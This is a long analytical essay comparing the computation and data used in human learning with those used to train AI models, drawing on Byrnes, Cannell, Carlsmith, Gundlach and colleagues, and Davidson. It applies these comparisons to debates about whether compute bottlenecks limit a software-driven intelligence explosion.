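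The last explanation is the brain's size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and larger models need less data to reach a given loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger lets it reach the same loss with about a quarter of the text, at nearly four times the computation. Even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh of the original amount of text. So unless brains follow a very different formula, their size explains little of a gap of several orders of magnitude.

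Size matters more for cars. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. Much of the error in a network that small comes from its size, and compensating for that takes a huge amount of data. Tesla and Waymo already train their systems in simulated worlds, so a lack of imagined practice can't be the main reason they need so many miles of driving.

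The essay concludes that training human-level AI is unlikely to take less than 1,000 times the computation that the best consumer card can do. Its author is much less sure about running the finished system, which might fit on such a card.

### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes replied in the comments that he expects cheap AI mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and that data efficiency was never his main reason. But he thinks the brain learns from less data in a sense that matters, and he challenged three parts of the case against this.

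One explanation was that a child's rich sensory experience makes up for how few words it hears. Byrnes recalled, without checking, that sight provides over 99% of the data reaching the brain, and sight and hearing together over 99.5%. Yet he said, without giving a source, that people who are born blind or are deafblind are about as able as anyone else except where the missing sense directly matters. If he is right, the quantity of sensory data can't explain much about human intelligence, though inherited knowledge and brain size still could.

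He also objected to comparing EfficientZero with people. Someone who replays yesterday's events in their head is paying little attention to what is happening now, so for people replay takes the place of new experience rather than adding to it. A program that plays a few real games and millions of imaginary ones has still needed millions of games. Jacob Cannell, who disagrees with Byrnes about most of this, similarly notes in *Brain Efficiency* that the earlier version of EfficientZero works through about as many states, real and imagined, as programs without an internal model. He also thinks people consider at least ten times fewer imagined positions per move than the best game-playing programs, and so must learn more from each one.

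In the third exchange, about driving, Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with a self-driving system's billions of miles, because the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. But he argued that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, since car companies would already have used one that could. The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, using over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied real driving. The author agreed that some ideas are still missing and expected them to require more computation, but added that this expectation might be a failure of imagination.

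Byrnes rejects the rival explanation that brains are simply enormous language models, because brains keep learning, don't learn purely by imitation, and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He concedes that the explanation is coherent and would account for both why brains need less data and why machines haven't caught up.

### Whether evolution left any slack

Cannell argues that evolution has already used up most of the room for improvement. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, AI that matched it could still improve a great deal, and might do so suddenly, but if the brain is close to the limit, AI that matches it has little room left to improve.

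Cannell estimates that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy a conventional computer of its size would need for the same operations. He bases that minimum on a practical version of Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase a bit. Some of the brain's apparent weaknesses are compromises. It is perhaps ten times wider than it needs to be, but a brain a tenth as wide would heat up to about 900°C without active cooling. It is a million times slower than a computer chip, but at a chip's speed it would draw some ten megawatts. The brain also wastes few steps, since people recognise what they see in between a tenth of a second and a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred stages of processing.

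*Brain Efficiency* mostly concerns the brain as a physical machine. Cannell discusses software in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. Evolution tested brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar ones in several separate lineages. AI researchers have since arrived at neural networks too. Cannell therefore thinks it unlikely that a radically better design remains to be found. He compares this to video games, where programmers usually get the most out of a new console within a few years and nobody will ever make a modern game engine run on a 1970s Atari.

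Cannell expects training human-level AI to take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single card performing 10^15 operations a second between 32 and 3,200 years. His view is still closer to Byrnes's than those figures suggest. In *Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train about 1,000 brain-sized minds on about 1,000 chips in a month or so, for around a million dollars. The chips would have to work together because each holds less than a thousandth of a brain's connections, but the average would still be one chip per mind.

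Much of the criticism of Cannell concerns energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is one rebuttal. Cannell replied there that his limit applies only to conventional computers, not to exotic ones that avoid erasing information. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, an appeal for more reviewers, found that answer persuasive. Experts also disagree. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of discussions with him (2020). In a conversation that Open Philanthropy published the same year, David Wolpert saw the brain's high energy use as a reason to presume that evolution had made it efficient.

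Energy efficiency hardly matters to the dispute about algorithms. Byrnes pointed out to Cannell that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, and companies would gladly pay that for a good scientist. Energy efficiency also doesn't show whether the operations are useful, since a computer can spend the least possible energy on every step of a badly written program.

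A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objected that if animal brains are also close to the limit, the post's argument would have ruled out the leap from chimpanzees to people. Cannell's argument from evolution's long search is harder to dismiss, though that search covered only what living cells can build.

### Saving data and computation together

Both sides accept that machines could learn from less data, but they disagree about whether one algorithm could cut both data and computation by several orders of magnitude. The experiments give little support to the idea. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text, but it takes just as much computation. Synthetic documents and imagined games also reduce the need for data by using more computation, and the gain from cellular automata is small. But these experiments can't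 rule out an untried algorithm that would cut both, and the brain may already run one.

The best evidence that the brain runs a much better algorithm comes from Cannell. In an exchange with Byrnes under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that the brain's language areas perform 10^21 to 10^22 operations while a person grows up, compared with 3 × 10^23 for training GPT-3. That is about 30 to 300 times less computation, and he estimated that they also use almost a thousand times less text. However, GPT-3 is an old model, and the language areas can draw on what the rest of the brain has learned from sight and touch.

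A more serious difficulty is that operations in a brain can't be compared directly with operations on a graphics chip. Most possible connections in the brain don't exist, and the brain does no work for the missing ones. Graphics chips are fast only when they multiply full tables of numbers, including all the zeros. Cannell therefore multiplies the brain's 10^14 operations a second by 100 in one place and by 1,000 in another to estimate what a chip would need, which removes most or all of the brain's saving over GPT-3. Byrnes starts from nearly the same count but divides by perhaps 100, because he thinks a programmer could leave out most of what neurons do. Their conversions differ by four to five orders of magnitude, at least as much as the gap between machines and the brain in Davidson and Houlden's central case.

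## The view that fixed hardware lowers the ceiling

Byrnes and Cannell both ask how much computation the best possible algorithm would need. Other researchers study the sources of past efficiency gains and suspect that many depended on having more chips. If they are right, a software-only loop could stall long before better algorithms ran out. Some algorithms help only with more computation than the loop has, and testing new ones also takes chips.

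The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular changes, but at small scales they could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

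### Efficiency as a function of scale

Researchers usually express the compute saved by a software change as one number, the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues replace this number with a function f(C), defined so that a model trained with the old method on C FLOP performs as well as one trained with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP. If f(C) is the same at every scale, one small experiment can measure it. If f(C) rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a small experiment understates the change's value to a large developer.

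The researchers first took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped in older versions of its components one at a time. They compared how much computation each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer formula for how the network's units respond to their inputs reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of marking each token's position by 1.44, and a better rule for adjusting the parameters by 1.67. Changing where the network rescales its internal numbers gave the largest reduction, a factor of 1.87. The choice of schedule for slowing down learning during training changed the computation needed by less than 5%.

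These gains also overlap. Multiplying them together, and including the gain from replacing an LSTM (the earlier standard recurrent network) with an early transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. When the researchers compared the modern transformer directly with the LSTM, they measured a 7.9-fold gain. They compare testing a single component to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts, so the test exaggerates the new engine's contribution. Any estimate that multiplies separate improvements, as Davidson and Houlden's does, risks the same error.

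### Two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

$$L - 1.9 = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here 1.9 is the estimated floor, C is the training computation and a is a constant. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as its budget grows. To match a transformer trained on C FLOP, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C to the power 0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in the transformer's budget. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

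An early transformer, without the later refinements, has an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. So the refinements help about equally at every scale, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers matters more as models get larger.

The other scale-dependent change is the rebalancing of model size and data that separates Chinchilla from Gopher. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any additional compute to train larger models and comparatively little to train on more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency lost by following this advice, using the Chinchilla formula rather than an experiment. At 10^18 FLOP the loss was very small. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical for a notable model in 2023, correcting the balance improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. That figure relies on the original Chinchilla constants.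 With the corrected ones the factor is about 2.4, but it still grows with scale.

Extrapolating both changes to 2023 budgets gives most of the missing gain:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

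The two scale-dependent changes account for about 3.1 of the total's 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88%. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the factor of 22,000 that the researchers wanted to explain. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

The finding also means that measured efficiency can rise steadily without new algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a series of transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and changes only the amount of computation, which grows each year. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. With a fixed stock of chips, the part of a rise in efficiency that comes from using more computation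 would stop.

### How far the evidence stretches

The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the whole final set of runs took three days on eight chips of a 2017 design. Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude, and that whether a gain depends on scale might change at larger scales. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain would be between 485 and 35,860 times, and the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. The researchers also admit that more careful tuning might make LSTMs scale better, since people have spent years learning to scale transformers but have put little effort into LSTMs.

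The study's result depends heavily on one extrapolated comparison, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in saying that it shows "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. But the study may also understate the effect. It counts mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two, whereas Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one paper that puts the gain at 7 times for 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20 times for 10^20. In both papers the gain grows with computation, though they disagree about its size.

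The study also leaves out two important sources of progress. One is training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which produced today's reasoning models. A model can learn this way only if it already solves some of the problems, so the method probably works badly for models below a certain size. Forethought thinks the method likely depends strongly on scale, but knows of no conclusive experiment.

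The other is training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained models using up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Their combined rate of improvement comes to about 15-fold over the six years, which is again less than the product of the separate gains, 44.

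The gain from data matters here because it appeared at a fixed, modest amount of computation. Automated researchers could look for more of it by testing different selections of text on small models. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which can absorb poor text along with the good. Most of the newer collections are also better selections from the same stock of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection can extract from it. They think research on model design has been valuable mainly because it removed instabilities and memory shortages that would have stopped larger training runs.

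### Testing ideas takes chips

Even if an algorithm would work well on existing chips, researchers first have to find it. They can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change will help, so they train models to find out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model, with the rest going to final training runs. Eth and Davidson name limited computation for experiments and the time it takes to train each new model as the two main obstacles to a software-only loop.

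Some tests also have to be run at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other changes help only at large scale, as with reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that fixed hardware would stop the loop early. Research needs both thinking and experimental data, they say, and more of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. Among the areas of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computation and the fastest progress. Better programming tools have already automated much of a researcher's work without dramatically speeding up progress. Economists estimate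 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, is 0.7 in American manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett say that a value this low in AI research would make the loop fizzle out before software became even ten times more efficient, but they concede that they know of no good estimate for AI research.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He could not tell how they had arrived at "less than an order of magnitude", so he reconstructed the argument with a standard formula from economics:

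$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Y is the speed of software progress, K the computation available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, each set to 1 today. The parameter ρ expresses how well labour can replace computation. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of K times L, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the speed can never exceed 2 to the power −1/ρ, however many AI researchers there are. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The formula then gives these speeds:

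| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

These limits affect how fast software can improve, not how far it can eventually go. But each improvement tends to take more research than the last, so progress slows once research can't get any faster.

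### Davidson's reply

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. The ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two in the underlying data, while the loop would change it by many orders of magnitude. The figures also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them more intelligent or faster at thinking. Estimates over longer periods show more substitution between labour and capital, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise in days.

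Davidson also finds the implied speed limits implausible. With ρ at −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. He thinks they could do much better by designing more informative experiments, running them at smaller scale, stopping unpromising ones early and making every piece of code faster. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Some routes to better AI, such as building better tools around a finished model, may also need few large experiments, and the feedback loop could run through whichever route worked best.

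Davidson's most direct reply is that researchers need experiments, not computation as such. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of these. Davidson responds that the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, so the world can run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed.

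Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken both halves of this reply. If the largest gains depend on scale, the compute needed for small experiments has fallen much less than the compute needed for large ones. By their estimate, a decade of algorithmic progress improved efficiency only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over the same period. And if growing budgets produced much of the measured progress, its steadiness doesn't show that researchers were finding new ideas just as easily with fewer near-frontier experiments.

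*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the one direct attempt to measure how easily labour can replace computation in AI research. It compares how developers changed their use of researchers and computation as the relative prices changed. The result depends almost entirely on how large an experiment has to be to be informative. In the baseline model, labour replaces computation easily. If experiments must instead keep pace with the size of the largest models, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, so extra labour is nearly useless without more chips. The data were thin, particularly on wages and research computation.

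Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value makes little difference early in the loop, but in the table a thousandfold increase in labour gives a speed of 32 if ρ is 0 and 10 if it is −0.2. He accepts that the bottleneck could well take hold after a few orders of magnitude of progress, and puts the chance of gaining five orders of magnitude in less than a year at 10 to 40%. In February 2026, Epoch AI put the same chance at about 15%, so by then the two organisations' forecasts were closer than their arguments suggest. By July, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) took the view that the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to stop AI from improving very quickly once it automates its own research.

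### What a fixed stock of chips still allows

A laboratory can still make scale-dependent gains when its stock of chips stops growing. Suppose a laboratory in 2012 had owned enough chips for training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and knew only about LSTMs. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, discovering the software of 2023 would have made it 3,360 times more efficient with the same chips. It would have missed only the further gains that appear in still larger runs. Scale-dependence therefore doesn't lower the ceiling for a given stock of chips, which is whatever the best software could do with them. But scale-dependence does mean that the historical record overstates how fast a laboratory with fixed chips would have advanced, because the record mixes new ideas with growing budgets.

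The size of the overstatement depends on the level at which the budget is fixed. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain when budgets grow with a 155-fold gain when the budget is held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from a single discovery, the transformer.

Algorithms whose advantage grows with scale are harder to find than to use, because small tests understate their benefit. A new design whose advantage grew as quickly as the transformer's did might make training ten times as efficient in a run that used all of a laboratory's chips. In a test with a hundredth of that computation, it would make training only about 1.7 times as efficient, which researchers could easily mistake for a routine refinement. With a ten-thousandth, it would appear to need more than three times as much computation as the existing design, and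 they would probably drop it.

Researchers limited to small experiments could still notice that a new design improves faster with size. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper curve with models of under 30 million parameters, which supports Davidson's point about small, well-chosen experiments. But such experiments are a poor guide to the size of the gain, because a modest error in the exponent changes the total in their extrapolation by a factor of about seven to eleven. A laboratory could use small tests to decide which designs deserve one of its few large tests.

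Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the training budget. Past that level, even a perfect research team would make no progress without more chips. They add that the real situation may be less severe, because developers have mainly had reason to look for algorithms that suit their growing budgets. Researchers in a loop with fixed chips would instead look for algorithms that make better use of the runs those chips allow, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues' tests can't show how many such algorithms exist, because they mostly covered changes that large developers had adopted. At least one technique does favor small budgets, since Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helps with small budgets and does harm with large ones.

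Forethought also describes algorithmic ideas as coming in pools, each accessible only once compute budgets reach a certain size. A loop with fixed chips would be confined to the pools already open, but it might not have exhausted them, and the newest would be the least explored. Past progress is a poor guide to how much each pool holds. A loop that started when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP could find algorithms that nobody was able to test at 10^27 FLOP.

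## How much computation and data human learning uses

Most estimates of how far algorithms are from the efficiency ceiling assume that a person's learning takes 10^24 FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits this figure to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who drew on a 2020 investigation by Joseph Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy.

### From synapses to a lifetime

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this number.

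He relies most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, modelling the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second.

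The functional method takes the computation machines need to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does and the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. He treats the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low. Some neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers, but he trusts those even less.

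The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to cap its computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature allows at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second under Landauer's limit. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that. Several experts, but not all, were confident in arguments of this kind, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive. He only briefly discusses the fourth method, which is based on how much information moves around the brain.

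Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He warns that he is a philosopher by training and that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low figures. A count of operations also leaves out memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a network the size of a brain, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so he had to regenerate the wiring at every time step.

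A person of 30 has lived for nearly 10^9 seconds, and 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds makes 10^24. Stopping at 18 and leaving out sleep would lower this by less than a factor of three. The uncertainty about the brain's speed matters far more:

| Brain's FLOP per second | Learning over 10^9 seconds | Compared with a 10^26 FLOP training run | Compared with a 10^28 FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|---|
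| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 times less | 1,000,000 times less |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 times less | 10,000 times less |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | equal | 100 times less |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 10,000 times more | 100 times more |

Later arguments have not narrowed the range. Byrnes's conversion between brains and chips gives 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP over a human lifetime, while Cannell's gives 10^25 to 10^26. A 10^26 FLOP training run would therefore waste nearly all its computation by Byrnes's estimate, but be about as efficient as a person by Cannell's.

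Carlsmith's figures are also estimates of how much computation would be enough, which he notes is generally easier to show than how much is necessary. So if his central figure is right, some algorithm can learn what a person learns with 10^24 FLOP, but a better one might need much less.

### The gap to the models of 2026

The gaps of four and five orders of magnitude between machines and people were based on forecasts that future training runs would use 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP. The actual figures now available are much lower.

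In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes post-training as well as the initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong. The trend in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would have predicted far more, because it has training computation growing 4.5-fold a year. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reportedly finished training in August 2022, so four more years of that growth would have brought the largest training runs to about 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

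On Carlsmith's central figure, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP used 100 times as much computation as a person, so the gap for most of these models is at most two orders of magnitude. It is probably larger for Anthropic's biggest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" allows for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more. Before the disclosure, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gave a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5. In a later reply, Nesov considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. On these guesses, the gap would be 3.1 orders of magnitude for Mythos 5 and 2.5 for Fable 5.

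Other companies may also use more computation. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He acknowledged that Anthropic has no access to its competitors' figures, which laboratories generally keep secret.

The FLOP is a little ambiguous as a unit, too. Chips can work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and do at least twice as many operations a second with 8-bit ones, so the same training run on the same chips can come out at quite different FLOP counts. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic trained one of its models partly by distillation from a larger one, whose training compute may not be included in the smaller model's total. The figure of 10^24 FLOP for a person similarly leaves out the computation it took to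 educate their teachers.

If training the first fully automated researcher also takes only 10^26 FLOP, the middle of Forethought's total range falls from eleven orders of magnitude to nine. But today's models can't do all of an AI company's research, and the first that can may need a larger training run.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio measures learning efficiency only if the person and the model end up with the same abilities, and they don't. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes as much computation as the upbringing of a hundred people. A hundred 30-year-olds, even if each had a different profession, would together know less about most subjects than a current Claude model. They could also do many things the model can't, such as learning an unfamiliar job over several months and remembering what went wrong. The model may already be more efficient at learning to recall written knowledge.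 But no amount of training computation has yet produced the ability to pick up a new skill on the job, so there is no ratio to calculate for that ability.

The figure of 10^24 FLOP for a person also excludes evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years and which some people would partly count as training. But the developer's figure of 10^26 FLOP excludes the experiments that led to the transformer and later refinements, so leaving out evolution keeps the two figures consistent.

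The size of the genome supports this. The genome holds about 10^9 bits and the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome can't set even one synapse in 10,000 individually. Evolution must have passed on something more like a learning algorithm with some built-in drives than a finished set of parameters. But a short program can take a very long search to find. Evolution's search doesn't affect how much computation and data learning needs once somebody has the algorithm, but it is highly relevant to whether automated researchers would find it.

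### Words, senses and tokens

Humans and language models seem to differ far more in how much data they learn from than in how much computation they use. A child hears about 100 million words by age 12. Language models typically train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), which is at least 10,000 times as many.

The ratio for computation is smaller because the brain is so much larger. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters (the ones that take part in processing each token) and saw about 60 tokens for each. For the person, Forethought counts every synapse as a parameter and every second of life as one data point. The rule that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP then gives:

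| Learner | Parameters or synapses (N) | Tokens or data points (D) | 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged 30 | 10^14 | 10^9 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Claude Opus 4, by Nesov's guess | 4.5 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^25 |

The model sees 27,000 times as much data as a person but has about 1/220 as many connections, so it uses about 120 times as much computation. The guess fits Anthropic's disclosure partly because Nesov adjusted it to fit. Still, the table shows that a model can be 27,000 times less efficient than a person with data but only about a hundred times less efficient with computation.

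One data point a second is an arbitrary way to count experience. The senses deliver perhaps 10^9 bits a second, or about 4 × 10^17 bits by the age of 18, leaving out sleep. The model's 2.7 × 10^13 training tokens take about 17 bits each to record, or some 5 × 10^14 bits. The young adult therefore gets nearly a thousand times as much raw data as the model, even though the model gets about 200,000 times as many words as a child. Most of the sensory bits are redundant, since one moment of sight looks much like the last, and Byrnes's point about people born blind suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on them. Nobody has a good estimate of how much is left after removing the repetition.

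Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model only as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. Its main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. Entrants may train on the text up to ten times and use as much computation as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

*BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first year's collections resembled what a child might hear, and the rest included other high-quality text. This may not matter much, since training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar in the English, French and German experiments the paper cites.

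In 2025, the winner of the 10-million-word track on language tasks was a model that learns by filling in hidden words and changes which words it hides as training goes on. Other strong entries combined this method with ordinary next-word prediction, or used a related method borrowed from image generators. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* lists them as the systems to beat. Hiding different words on each pass turns one sentence into several exercises, so these methods learn more from a text by using more computation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round, which kept both limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

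BabyLM can show how much grammar a model learns from a child's supply of words, because in its best-known test the model has to pick the correct sentence from two nearly identical ones. It is a poor test of whether the brain has a better algorithm. Ten passes over 100 million words is about 1.3 billion tokens, so training a model with 100 million parameters takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. By the age of 12, a child's brain has done about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or half a million times as much. Much of that is for seeing and moving, but even a thousandth of it would be 500 times the computation used to train the model. If a BabyLM model falls short of a child, the reason could be the algorithm, the missing senses or too little computation.

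### Is the brain short of data?

The largest of Forethought's seven possible improvements on the brain comes from applying the Chinchilla formula to a person. With the corrected constants, 10^14 synapses as parameters and 10^9 seconds as tokens, the formula gives:

$$L = 1.817 + \frac{482}{(10^{14})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085}{(10^{9})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.817 + 0.007 + 1.064 = 2.89$$

Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. A learner with as little experience as a human would do about as well with far fewer connections than the brain has.

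Reaching the same loss takes the least compute when the two penalties are balanced, at 0.55 for size and 0.52 for data. That requires about 290 million parameters, 7 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The brain's 6 × 10^23 FLOP is about 50,000 times as much, or 4.7 orders of magnitude more. Forethought first estimated a gain of more than five orders of magnitude from a chart, and Besiroglu's more careful calculation for them gave 4.5.

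The balanced model therefore uses seven times as much data as a person and has about 1/340,000 as many connections. If the formula held for brains, the model would be as capable as an adult. One gaming card of the kind Byrnes has in mind could train it in under two days at full speed. Patel and Han's largest training runs used nearly this much computation, and nobody has found a model of this size that could do a person's job.

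The formula also fails in the other direction. For the best split of the brain's 6 × 10^23 FLOP between model size and data, the formula gives about 74 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The predicted loss for that split is 1.97, far better than the brain's 2.89, yet Chinchilla got a third of the questions wrong on MMLU.

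The comparison may be plausible as a claim about loss, since people get no training in guessing the next token of a web page and may well be bad at it. But Forethought needs the formula to predict ability at AI research, and a model can match a person's loss on text without matching the person's other abilities.

The count of data points is just as doubtful. If a person takes in more than one a second, the data penalty falls and the balanced model has to be much larger:

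| Data points per second | Balanced model's parameters | Balanced model's tokens | Training FLOP | Compared with a person's 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 million | 7 billion | 1.2 × 10^19 | 80,000 times less |
| 10 | 3.2 billion | 69 billion | 1.3 × 10^21 | 760 times less |
| 100 | 34 billion | 650 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 7 times less |
| 1,000 | 340 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12 times more |

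At a thousand data points a second, which is still tiny beside 10^9 bits, the saving disappears. The brain's limited compute gives some support to the figure of one a second. At 6 FLOP per synapse for each data point, a brain doing 10^15 FLOP a second could process only about two data points a second if it used all its synapses for each. It could process more by using a small part of its network for each, as a mixture-of-experts model does. But Hoffmann and colleagues' formula wouldn't apply to such a brain, because they fitted it to models that use every parameter on every token.

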